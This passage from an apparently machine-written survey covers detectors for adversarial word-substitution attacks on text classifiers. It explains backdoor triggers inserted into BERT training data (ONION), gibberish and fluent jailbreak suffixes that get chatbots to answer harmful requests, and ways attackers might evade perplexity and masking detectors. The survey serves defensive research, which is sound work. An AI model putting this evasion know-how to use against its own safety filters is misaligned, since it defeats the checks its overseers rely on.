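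FGWS can also miss misspellings because it may not find synonyms for them. "Hilarius" is rare enough for FGWS to select, but it isn't in WordNet and may have no GloVe vector. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives no FGWS results for two attacks that alter characters, because FGWS couldn't find synonyms for some of the altered words.

### Honest rare words

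FGWS flags unaltered text when it replaces a genuine rare word with one that isn't equivalent. One SST-2 sentence compares a film to "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch", "jersey" to "new" and "techno" to "music". The classifier's prediction changed from negative (83.6% confidence) to positive (65.7%). The resulting score was 0.49, nearly as high as the score for the "odoriferous" comedy.

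Technical terms are vulnerable to this for two reasons. FGWS counts words in the classifier's training data, so a term common among musicians or engineers can be rare if that data consists of film reviews. Technical terms also tend to have few exact synonyms, and their nearest neighbours among word vectors are often words from the same field with different meanings. In an IMDb review of a concert DVD, FGWS changed "playback" to "editing" and "logistics" to "transport". It also changed "wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree recommend", and the label flipped from positive to negative.

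But a rare word alone doesn't trigger an alarm. FGWS replaced "candidate", "stump" and "speech" with "nomination", "stamp" and "words" in a sentence about a politician, and the classifier's prediction stayed 100% positive. Replacing the rare words in all the clean test texts lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. False alarms come from texts where a rare word, or a bad substitute for it, affects the label.

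*Broken-Token* (2025) measures rarity by the average number of characters per token instead of by word counts. Rare text breaks into more and shorter tokens, so a low average is a sign of something unusual. The method targets encoded or enciphered prompts, where nearly every token is short. One rare synonym barely changes the average. If "uproarious" takes three tokens and replaces a one-token word in a 200-token review averaging 4.5 characters per token, the average falls to about 4.46.

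### From word counts to context

Word frequency can't reveal that "stop" is wrong in "decided to stop it out", because "stop" is a common word. Counting sequences of words can help. *Less is More* (2023) defines the n-gram frequency of a text as the average number of times its sequences of n words occur in the training data, and finds that word-level attacks tend to lower it. For example, "the same ancient" is presumably much rarer than "the same old", even though word frequency alone wouldn't flag "ancient".

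Most longer word sequences never occur in a training set, so counts soon become too sparse to score them. Language models can estimate a word's probability even in contexts that were not in their training data. The most obvious score, the perplexity of the whole text, is poor at detecting a single odd word unless the text is very short.

Suppose a replacement adds 5.3 to the total surprisal, as "uproarious" did, and the average surprisal of clean texts varies from one text to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the averages are normally distributed, the detector's AUROC is Φ(5.3/(0.3n√2)) for a text of n tokens, where Φ is the normal distribution function:

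| Tokens in the text | Rise in average surprisal | Rise in perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 94% | 94% |
| 25 | 0.21 | 24% | 69% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 11% | 60% |
| 200 | 0.03 | 3% | 52% |

The 0.3 is invented, and short texts vary more than long ones in practice, so the top rows make perplexity look more effective than it is. Even so, in a 200-token review, the differences between clean texts are much larger than the effect of the replacement.

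### Removing a word and measuring the change

ONION scores each word by how much the perplexity falls when that word is deleted. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built it against *backdoor* attacks, in which someone poisons a classifier's training data so that a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", makes it output a label of the attacker's choice. If p_0 is the perplexity of the full text under GPT-2 and p_i is the perplexity without word i, the suspicion score is

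f_i = p_0 − p_i

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier.

Suppose someone inserts "cf" before "hilarious" in "The film was hilarious from start to finish", and "cf" has a surprisal of 12 but leaves the other surprisals unchanged. The perplexity rises from 9.4 to 27.7. Deleting "cf" would reverse that rise, so its suspicion score is 18.3. Deleting an ordinary word with a surprisal of 2 would raise the perplexity to 32.7, because the 12 would be averaged over fewer words, so that word's score is −5.0.

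Replaced words are harder to detect than inserted ones because deleting a replaced word leaves the sentence incomplete. Without "uproarious", the sentence reads "The film was from start to finish". If the deletion raises the surprisal of "from" from 2 to 6, the perplexity falls only from 18.2 to 13.1, and the score for "uproarious" is 5.1. If the surprisal of "from" had stayed at 2, the score would have been 10.8. "Uproarious" still stands out, since "hilarious" in the same place would score −3.7, but it stands out less than an inserted word would.

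ONION scores each word separately, but the score still depends on an average over the whole text. In a 200-word text with an average surprisal of 2, the same "cf" would score only 0.38 instead of 18.3, so a single threshold can't suit both lengths. Comparing total surprisal before and after deleting the word would avoid this, because the difference is 12 in both cases.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on SST-2 with a backdoored BERT classifier and rare trigger words. It removed about 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it removed were triggers. In clean sentences it removed 0.63 words on average, though 71% of the sentences lost none. Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare. Their average frequency rank in GPT-2's training corpus was 637,106, compared with 148,340 for the dataset as a whole. In one sentence about an actor's "jump from little screen to big", it deleted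 "screen" along with the trigger "mn".

These mistakes lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean text by only about one percentage point across all the attacks and datasets. But a false alarm does more harm when the system discards a whole review than when it drops one word, so an error rate that is tolerable for ONION may not be tolerable for a detector that rejects reviews.

Among other triggers, deletion worked better against individual words than against whole sentences. On SST-2, ONION lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 38% for rare trigger words, and from 93% to 39% for common words in the wrong place, which a frequency threshold would ignore. When the trigger was an entire inserted sentence, the rate fell only from 100% to 76%. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence makes it less fluent, so no word in it has a high score.

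*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses ONION to detect whole poisoned texts, and treats a large change in perplexity after deleting a token as evidence of poisoning. The paper also criticises defences that look for anomalies only in the input or output, because they require a lot of computation and an informed attacker can easily evade them. ONION runs the language model n + 1 times to score a text of n words.

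### Predicting a hidden word from both sides

A left-to-right model scores a word before it has processed anything that follows. Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa use both sides. The detector hides the word at position k and computes

s_k = −log p(x_k | all the other tokens)

Masking a word suits replacements better than deleting it, because the word's position stays in the sentence. The model predicts what belongs in "The film was ___ from start to finish", and the detector looks up the probability of "uproarious". Like ONION, this method takes one run of the model per word.

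Whether a word is odd can depend on the words that follow it. After "I was born in New", a left-to-right model has to assign some probability to "Jersey", "Orleans" and "Zealand". A masked model given "I was born in New ___ City" should put nearly all its probability on "York".

When a word consists of several tokens, the detector has to hide all of them and then combine their probabilities. If "uproarious" is split into three tokens and the detector hides only one, the other two make the hidden one easy to predict, and the surprisal is misleadingly low.

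### Strange passages in prompts

Chatbots gave perplexity filters a new use from 2023. Attackers had found that they could get a chatbot to answer a harmful request by appending a string of tokens, chosen by automatic search, that often looked like gibberish. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, locate such strings by giving each token a label c_i, which is 1 for adversarial and 0 for normal. They choose the labels that minimise

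Σ [(1 − c_i) s_i + c_i log V] + λ Σ |c_(i+1) − c_i| + μ Σ c_i

s_i is the surprisal of token i, and V is the number of printable tokens. A token labeled normal adds its surprisal to the objective, while one labeled adversarial adds log V, as if the token had been drawn at random from the vocabulary. The λ term penalizes each switch between normal and adversarial labels, and μ reflects how common attacks are expected to be.

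By this rule, a run of m tokens in the middle of a text is worth labelling as adversarial if

Σ (s_i − log V) > 2λ + μm

The default settings are λ = 20 and μ = −1, and with 50,000 printable tokens, log V is 10.8. A lone word would then need a surprisal of about 50, or a probability around 10^−22, to be flagged. A run of 20 tokens needs an average surprisal of only 11.8, or 10.8 if it comes at the end of the prompt, where only one switch is penalized.

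Hu and colleagues chose this design because, they argue, a surprising token among ordinary ones is probably just a rare word in normal text. The λ term keeps names and technical terms from being flagged, but it also prevents the method from finding a single replaced word. Setting λ to zero would remove this obstacle and put the cut-off for any one token at 9.8. However, "uproarious", at 9.2, would still pass, and a slightly more surprising name would be flagged.

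The method correctly distinguished 107 prompts with an adversarial string from 107 without, even with the smallest version of GPT-2. It found 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked were adversarial. These were easy cases, because the search that produced the strings did nothing to keep them readable.

Later attacks try to stay readable. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested detectors on 1,012 prompts from five attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six chat models, which the matching made almost inevitable. They also split each prompt into windows of 1 to 20 tokens and scored it by the highest average surprisal in any window. Using the best window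 size for each model raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.91.

For two of the six models, the best window was a single token, so the detector used only the highest surprisal in the prompt. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse because they mixed adversarial tokens with harmless ones. Whole-text perplexity dilutes the signal in the same way, but on a larger scale.

Their own detector tracks *entropy*, the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's predictions. It keeps a running total of each token's entropy minus a baseline, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best window. It is unsuitable for detecting a single replaced word, though. The model computes the entropy at a position before it reads the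 token there, so a strange word can only affect later entropies, and the running total is designed to ignore brief spikes.

These filters can also flag harmless prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms. Some newer work, such as *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026), looks for attacks in the uncertainty of the model's output instead of in the input.

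### Unlikely, ungrammatical and out of place

A high surprisal can mean that a word is wrong, or only that it is rare. Several recent papers on grammar examine this ambiguity. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) used eight models to compare ordinary grammatical sentences with rarer grammatical ones and with odd or ungrammatical ones, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

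*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) helps explain why. In its experiments, models gave the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical version about 80% of the time. But when all the sentences were pooled, using probability to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical never gave an AUROC above 0.75, because differences in topic, wording and length obscured the effect of the error. A detector of replaced words has the harder, pooled task, because it never has the original sentence for comparison.

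One of the better scores in that paper, SLOR, corrects for word frequency. It subtracts the log-probability the tokens would have from their frequencies alone and divides by length:

SLOR(x) = [log p(x) − Σ log q(x_i)] / n

where q(x_i) is the overall frequency of token i. Each token contributes its frequency-based surprisal, −log q(x_i), minus its surprisal in context. Suppose "uproarious" makes up one word in two million, for a frequency-based surprisal of 14.5. In the film sentence its surprisal is 9.2, so it contributes +5.3: the word is rare, but the context makes it much more likely than usual. If "ancient" makes up one word in 20,000 and has a surprisal of 11 in "the same ancient killings", it contributes 9.9 − 11 = −1.1, which marks it as slightly out of place.

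The correction would therefore help detect common replacement words that FGWS misses, and it would avoid flagging legitimate technical terms in a technical context. However, it would also miss an attacker's rare synonyms when they suit the sentence. In a given sentence, "uproarious" has the same frequency and surprisal whether the original writer or an attacker chose it, so a detector has to choose between flagging legitimate words and missing replacements.

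Models may contain some of the information that their probabilities lack. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal vectors, and found that they judged grammaticality better than sentence probabilities did. The probabilities were better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. Many bad synonyms are grammatical but implausible, as in "an odoriferous comedy", so surprisal may detect them better than it detects grammatical errors.

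### Oddballness

In the earlier worked example, the maximum lost most of its advantage because names raised the surprisal as much as a replacement did. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2025) proposes a score that can separate names from replacements. The paper starts with bridge, where every deal has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10^28. No particular deal should surprise anyone, because all the others were just as unlikely and one of them had to happen.

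In "I was born in ___, a small village", a good model spreads its probability over a huge number of place names, so any name that appears will have a low probability without being strange. An equally improbable word would be very strange in "I was born in New ___ City".

Oddballness measures how much probability the model gave to *likelier* alternatives. For an outcome with probability p_i, it is

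ξ(p_i) = Σ_j max(0, p_j − p_i)

Only outcomes with a probability higher than p_i contribute to the sum. The score is 1 for an impossible outcome and 0 for the most likely one, which includes any outcome with a probability above 50%.

If one outcome has a probability of 1% and another has 99%, the oddballness of the unlikely one is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If a hundred outcomes each have a probability of 1%, each has an oddballness of 0. A 1% outcome has a surprisal of 4.6 in both cases.

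In the film sentence, suppose ten words are likelier than "hilarious" after "The film was" and their probabilities add up to 0.45. "Hilarious" has a probability of 0.02, so it scores 0.45 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.25. Suppose also that a thousand words are likelier than "uproarious" and their probabilities add up to 0.95. "Uproarious" has a probability of 0.0001, so it scores 0.95 − 1000 × 0.0001 = 0.85.

For "The film was directed by ___", a model might assign equal probability to 5,000 names. Each name would have a probability of 0.0002 and a surprisal of 8.5, close to the 9.2 of "uproarious", but an oddballness of 0. Real predictions are less even. If a hundred famous directors share half the probability and 2,500 obscure ones share the rest, an obscure name still has a probability of 0.0002, but its oddballness is 100 × (0.005 − 0.0002) = 0.48. This is well below 0.85, so oddballness still separates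 the name from the replacement.

An attacker could use the same property by placing a rare synonym in a position with many possible continuations, where it scores lower than in a predictable position. The attacker can often choose where to make the change.

Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on grammatical errors, mostly in essays by language learners. They marked a word as an error if its score passed a threshold, which they tuned on separate data, and measured F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. On the English FCE dataset, these were the results:

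| Model | F0.5 with probability | F0.5 with oddballness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Largest GPT-2 and RoBERTa Large combined | 39.3 | 43.2 |

Oddballness was better with every model, but only by one to four points. RoBERTa did worse than GPT-2 despite using the context on both sides of a word, but combining the two gave the best result, presumably because they make different mistakes. Oddballness helped more in some other languages. With Mistral 7B, it raised F0.5 from 41.9 to 46.6 in Czech and from 31.4 to 36.7 in German.

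The best thresholds for oddballness also varied less than those for probability. In the multilingual tests, the best probability threshold ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003, a factor of 50, while the best oddballness threshold stayed between 0.79 and 0.95. A stable threshold matters when a detector has to work on texts unlike the ones used to tune it.

Systems trained to find errors still score much higher, with the best one in the comparison reaching 72.9 on FCE. Learner errors also differ from attacks because they include wrong verb forms and prepositions, which make the text ungrammatical, whereas a synonym attack tries to keep it grammatical. Graliński and colleagues didn't test replaced synonyms, so the case for using oddballness on them depends on the argument about names and on these modest gains.

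Asking a newer model to find the error doesn't easily solve the problem. *M-GATE* (2026) tested 53 models on a balanced set of correct and incorrect sentences in many languages. Even with the best settings for each model, 29 did no better than chance. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached a correlation of 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The benchmark uses the hardest items for each language, so everyday errors should be easier to detect. However, the models typically erred by accepting sentences with subtle errors as correct.

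## Masking suspicious words and watching the classifier

Word counts and surprisal can't distinguish a rare synonym chosen by an attacker from one chosen by a reviewer, but changes in the classifier's output can help. An adversarial substitution has to change the classifier's answer, and attacks usually do this with only a few words. If a detector masks those words, the classifier should become less confident in its new answer or return to the old one. Masking a few words of a clean text should matter less, because the remaining words usually support the same label.

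Attacks also tend to stop as soon as they succeed, which leaves the wrong label easy to reverse. *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport", which the classifier labels Sci/Tech. The label stays the same when the PWWS attack replaces "test" with "tryout", and when it replaces "wireless" with "tuner" or "radio". Replacing "wireless" with "radiocommunication" changes the label to Business, and the attack ends there. Putting "wireless" back is enough to restore the right label.

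Masking words should change the classifier's prediction less in clean text than in text with replaced words. Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) point out in *GradMask* that training usually includes dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so models learn to cope with small losses of information.

### Hiding every word in turn

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measure each word's influence with a score called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let y* be the label it predicts for the full text. The detector replaces word i with a marker for an unknown word, runs the classifier again and computes

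WDR_i = (logit of y*) − (highest logit of any other label)

A positive value means that y* still wins without the word. A negative value means that hiding this one word changes the answer.

Mosca and colleagues give the example of a negative review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later mentions "a sick joke". An attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labels the review positive.

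| Word hidden | WDR, original review | WDR, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Masking either "tough" or "silly" alone restores the negative label. The original review keeps its label even when "worst", its most important word, is masked.

With two labels, a lead of 4.02 corresponds to a probability of 98%, so it is hard to tell from the classifier's confidence alone that the review was altered. But masking "absolutely", which the attacker did not change, lowers that probability to 69%. The replacements seem to have made the whole prediction fragile, so that masking even an unchanged word can weaken it.

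The detector sorts a text's WDR scores, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They found that the first three scores in the sorted list had the most effect on its decisions. They take this to suggest that two or three replacements are enough to fool the classifier in most texts.

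They then tested the same detector, WDR, on other attacks, classifiers and datasets without retraining it. Its F1 was 92.1% in the setting it was trained on, 94.2% against TextFooler and 88.0% against BAE. FGWS, the frequency-based detector, reached only 65.6% against BAE, whose replacements fit their context and needn't be rare. FGWS had the higher F1 in only five of 28 comparisons, some of which used a version of WDR trained on news items.

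Two of those five involved short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which average about 19 words. Against PWWS, the IMDb-trained detector's F1 fell to 74.1%, compared with 78.9% for FGWS. It still caught 85.1% of the altered reviews, so false alarms were the main problem. Half of the test texts were clean, and these figures imply that the detector flagged more than a third of the clean ones. Mosca and colleagues argue that a short review may contain only one or two words that matter, so hiding an original word affects the classifier much as hiding a replacement does.

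Lowering the detector's decision threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. On IMDb, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4% and the share of clean reviews flagged from 10.5% to 17.7%. That increase in false alarms is large for a system that receives mostly clean text, although Mosca and colleagues call the downside small because F1 fell by only about two points.

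WDR also runs the classifier once for every word, so checking one answer for a 200-word review takes about 200 runs.

### Choosing words by gradient

GradMask avoids most of those runs by estimating which words matter before it hides any. For each token t, it computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the vector e_t that represents the token at the input:

g_t = ∇ L(x, c) with respect to e_t

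Here c is the label the classifier predicts for the text x, and L is the loss the text would incur if c were the correct label. The length of g_t estimates how strongly a small change in the token's vector would affect that loss. GradMask masks the K tokens with the longest gradients all at once, which gives a masked text m, and computes

w = (f(x)_c − f(m)_c)²

where f(x)_c is the probability of label c. It flags the text if w exceeds a threshold.

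GradMask needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier to get the gradients, plus another forward pass for the masked text. The backward pass requires access to the classifier's weights, so the method doesn't suit a company that uses someone else's classifier over the internet. Unlike WDR, it doesn't train a detector on altered texts.

Moon and colleagues tested the masking method on a RoBERTa classifier. On IMDb, the method's AUROC was between 95% and 96.4% against four attacks. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered reviews, it flagged 7% to 10% of the clean ones, compared with 78% to 94% for FGWS. Results varied more between attacks on AG News, a dataset of short news items. At the same detection rate, the method flagged 6% of the clean texts for TextFooler but 35% for BAE. On the single sentences of SST-2, it flagged 62% of the clean ones for BAE.

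K ranges from 1 to 3 in these results and differs between attacks on the same dataset. This probably makes the results slightly better than they would be in practice, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

Moon and colleagues also restricted attackers to common words, and the attackers still found replacements that fooled the classifier. GradMask can still check such texts by masking suspicious words and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

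### Filling the gap with other words

Two detectors replace the suspicious word with real words. VoteTRANS takes candidates from an existing attack, such as the WordNet synonyms that PWWS uses, and runs the classifier on the text with each candidate. It flags the text if, for any word, most candidates lead to a different label or the vote is tied. Masked Language Model-based Detection (MLMD), introduced in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, hides each word and uses a model such as BERT to generate k words for the gap. Its score is the share of all the resulting texts that get a different label. Because the score averages over every position, a long text can score low even if it was altered. If only one position in a 200-word text affects the label, the score can't exceed 0.005. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial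 Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many positions contribute nothing to detection, so its newer version of MLMD uses gradients to skip them. Nguyen-Son and colleagues report an average F1 of 93.0% for VoteTRANS, compared with 85.4% for WDR and 77.5% for FGWS, using a version that included a second classifier's votes and drew its candidates from the same attack that had altered the text. When that version used PWWS candidates against BAE on short reviews, its F1 fell from 79.1% to 65.5%. VoteTRANS is also slowest on clean text, because it stops at the first disagreement and a clean text may not have one. Without the second classifier, it took 3.3 seconds for a clean IMDb review and 0.7 seconds for an altered one.

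### RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard, from Zhu and colleagues, picks words that look out of place instead of words that influence the classifier's output. It uses part of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020 whose training resembles an attack. In training, a model called the generator fills in about 15% of the tokens in a sentence with plausible guesses. A second model, the *discriminator*, then labels every token as original or replaced. If the generator guesses the original token, the correct label is "original".

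RTD-Guard uses the finished discriminator without any further training:

1. Run the discriminator on the text x. It gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which produces the masked text m.
3. Query the classifier once with x and once with m. If c is the label it gives x, compute S = (f(x)_c − f(m)_c)².
4. Flag the text if S is greater than 0.09.

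The threshold corresponds to a change in confidence of more than 0.3. Zhu and colleagues square the change to amplify large shifts. Squaring doesn't change how texts rank, so it doesn't affect AUROC or TPR10, but it does mean that a large rise in confidence triggers an alarm just as a large fall does.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a news item reports that Wiltshire Police warned about phishing after "its fraud squad chief was targeted". The classifier labels it Sci/Tech with a probability of 0.97. An attack changes three words to produce "its hoax battalion leiter", and the label changes to World, with a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masks "hoax", "battalion" and the first piece of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" earlier in the item. The classifier then returns to Sci/Tech with a probability of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for World. The confidence in World therefore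 falls by at least 0.50, and S is at least 0.25, so RTD-Guard flags the text. The original item would pass if masking five of its tokens left Sci/Tech with a probability of at least 0.67.

The discriminator doesn't have to find every replacement. In a report on an Olympic cyclist, an attack replaced eleven words and changed the classifier's label from Sports to Sci/Tech. RTD-Guard masked five of the replacements and left phrases such as "routing bicycles" in place, but the classifier returned to Sports with a probability of 0.98. In another item, RTD-Guard used two of its five masks on "#" and ";", which were left over from a badly encoded apostrophe, and the classifier still returned to the correct label.

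In all three examples the attack left the classifier unsure, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72 for the wrong label after the attack, compared with at least 0.97 for the original label before it. The baseline of flagging texts with a low top probability might have caught these without masking, but it would have missed the altered film review that WDR caught, where the classifier was 98% confident.

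#### Varying the masks and the number of masked tokens

Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of neutralising the suspicious tokens on AG News:

| What happens to the suspicious tokens | AUROC, TextFooler | AUROC, PWWS | AUROC, BAE | AUROC, TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Replaced with the unknown-word marker | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Deleted | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
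| Filled in by ELECTRA's generator | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

Masking performed best against every attack, but it beat the worst alternative by at most 1.3 points. Deleting a word leaves a broken sentence, which hampered ONION but seems to affect a topic classifier much less. Filling the gap with a natural word doesn't help, which suggests that choosing the right tokens matters more than how they are altered.

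As the number of masked tokens grew, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because of more false alarms, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the words each method picks in clean text. GradMask uses gradients, which pick the words that carry the meaning, such as "hilarious" in a positive review, and masking several of them removes the evidence for the correct label. RTD-Guard's discriminator mostly picks words such as names, which the classifier doesn't need.

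This explanation seems right for names in a film review, but names may matter more in other tasks. For example, a topic classifier could rely heavily on the name of a football club to recognise a sports report, so masking the name could produce a false alarm.

The discriminator comes in three sizes, with 14, 110 and 335 million parameters. The largest did best on AG News, where its AUROC against BAE was 97.8%, compared with 95.2% for the smallest. On IMDb and Yelp, however, the middle size matched or beat the largest in five of the eight comparisons. These results don't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that larger discriminators do progressively better across all attacks and datasets. Whatever its size, the discriminator must be trained on the language of the text, so the method doesn't yet work reliably across languages.

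#### Running time

RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 AG News texts altered by TextFooler, or about 14 milliseconds per text. WDR took 384.1 seconds, GradMask 168.3 and FGWS 78.3. Labelling the texts once without a detector took 8.9 seconds.

These figures agree well with the number of runs each method needs. RTD-Guard's two queries take 17.8 seconds, and the discriminator takes the remaining 17.5. WDR's total is equivalent to 43 classifier runs per text, close to the median AG News length of 44 tokens. The gap should be wider on IMDb, where the median is 161 tokens, because WDR needs more runs for longer texts while RTD-Guard always makes two queries.

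GradMask's time of 168.3 seconds is harder to explain. Moon and colleagues say the method needs at most about one forward and one backward pass, but it took nearly 19 times as long as labelling the texts. Some of the extra time may come from the implementation Zhu and colleagues used, so the comparison with GradMask is less reliable than the one with WDR.

### Measuring how far the text's vector moves

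A classifier's answer can stay the same while its internal vectors change. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use those vectors as their signal. GPS averages the contextual embeddings from the classifier's last layer into a single vector e for the text. It ranks the words by importance, masks each of the top 20 separately and recomputes the average, which gives a vector e_k for each masked word k. The word's sensitivity is

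s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so s_k is 0 when masking the word leaves the direction unchanged. A small BiLSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in both directions, then receives each word's sensitivity and importance in the order the words appear in the text. It learns to distinguish clean texts from altered ones, so GPS needs altered texts for training. GPS also needs access to the classifier's internals.

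Tuck and Verma illustrate this with "The film was severely awful", which an attack changes to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, twice the 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original. Masking "film" or "severely" in the altered sentence gives only 0.010 or 0.012.

The tests covered three attacks, three datasets and two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. When words were selected using gradients, the average sensitivity was 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in clean ones. When GPS selected words at random, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, so the ratio of altered to clean was almost the same.

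The random result doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that replaced words are disproportionately sensitive. In a 200-word review with ten replacements, 20 random words would include only one replacement on average. Most of the extra sensitivity in such a text must come from words the attacker didn't change, as with "absolutely" in the WDR example. Tuck and Verma do conclude that instability is a property of adversarial examples regardless of how the detector chooses words.

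Choosing the right words still improves detection. Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier, the accuracies were:

| Attack | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, words chosen by gradient | Correlation between finding the altered words and detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71% | 83% | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | 78% | 89% | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug | 83% | 93% | −0.103 |

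Like BAE, BERT-Attack uses a masked language model to find replacement words that fit the context. It was the hardest attack to detect, and detection accuracy was 75.5% on IMDb reviews classified by DeBERTa. The paper claims an accuracy of over 85%. The average across all 18 settings is above that figure, but five of the six BERT-Attack results are below it. A rival detector, which measures how sharply the classifier's loss can rise near a text, did better against BERT-Attack on IMDb and Yelp with both classifiers.

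The correlations in the table relate detection accuracy to how highly each ranking method placed the altered words. For the two attacks that replace whole words, better rankings went with better detection. DeepWordBug, which changes individual letters, showed no such relationship, although detection accuracy was highest for this attack. On IMDb, masking 20 random words detected DeepWordBug with about 93% accuracy on both classifiers. Successfully detecting misspelt text therefore doesn't show that GPS has located the misspellings.

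The detector generalized poorly from misspellings to synonyms. When trained on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack. A detector trained on BERT-Attack reached an F1 of 86.2% on DeepWordBug.

Results for GPS also weaken part of the case against gradients. Zhu and colleagues argue that a defender's ranking is worse because the attacker chose words by their importance to the correct label, while the defender can only measure importance to the wrong one. But in Yelp reviews with up to six altered words, Tuck and Verma's gradient ranking put more than 80% of those words among its top 20, so gradients seem to find replacements well enough. Gradients also pick out meaningful words in clean text, but this may matter less for GPS because it masks words one at a time.

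GPS kept more than 98% of its F1 score when it masked five words instead of 50. With five words, it needs nearly as few runs as RTD-Guard, but it still requires more access to the classifier.

### Rare words that change nothing

Suppose a long, enthusiastic review mentions "a small cinema", and someone changes "cinema" to "picturedrome". ELECTRA's discriminator might well rank the new word first. But the review's praise remains, so masking the word might move the probability of "positive" only from 0.99 to 0.98. RTD-Guard's score would then be 0.0001, far below 0.09, and the text would pass. WDR and GradMask would be even less likely to flag it, because their scores depend on the classifier's output from the start.

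The reported detection rates don't measure how often this happens, because Tuck and Verma leave out every attack that failed to change the label. The usual definition of an adversarial example also excludes such texts. Yet they are common, and when Ren and colleagues replaced words with random synonyms, about half of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly kept their labels. GPS might detect some of these texts if the replacements shift the text's vector without changing the label, but its test sets don't include them.

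For a system that only needs correct labels, missing "picturedrome" does no harm, and ignoring harmless names is an advantage over surprisal. Missing the word does matter to the company in Yoo and colleagues' example, which wants to discard every altered review. That company would need to score how odd the word itself is, for instance with the discriminator's probabilities, and would again get false alarms from names.

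Original words that strongly influence the classifier can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. In "The film was hilarious from start to finish", only "hilarious" expresses an opinion. If masking it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.55, the squared change is 0.18, twice RTD-Guard's threshold. The discriminator may give "hilarious" a low suspicion score, but RTD-Guard masks five tokens whatever the length of the text, and this sentence has only eight words, so it could still be masked. Zhu and colleagues tested datasets with median lengths of 44, 152 and 161, so their results don't cover reviews this short. A mixed review to which the classifier assigns nearly even probabilities could cause a false alarm at any length.

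An attacker who knows about the detector could also make the wrong answer less fragile by continuing to replace words after the label changes or by spreading the effect over many words. Mosca and colleagues warn that detectors like theirs could encourage attacks that don't rely on a few words, and they leave attacks designed to evade WDR for future work. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* tested attackers who could query its detector, which votes over random substitutions. It suggests that the randomness makes it harder to search for a text that evades detection, but it tested this only on AG News with an older convolutional classifier.

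## Density and distance in the model's internal representations

The detectors in this section compare the classifier's internal representation of a text with its representations of ordinary texts. Unlike the masking detectors, they do not change the text.

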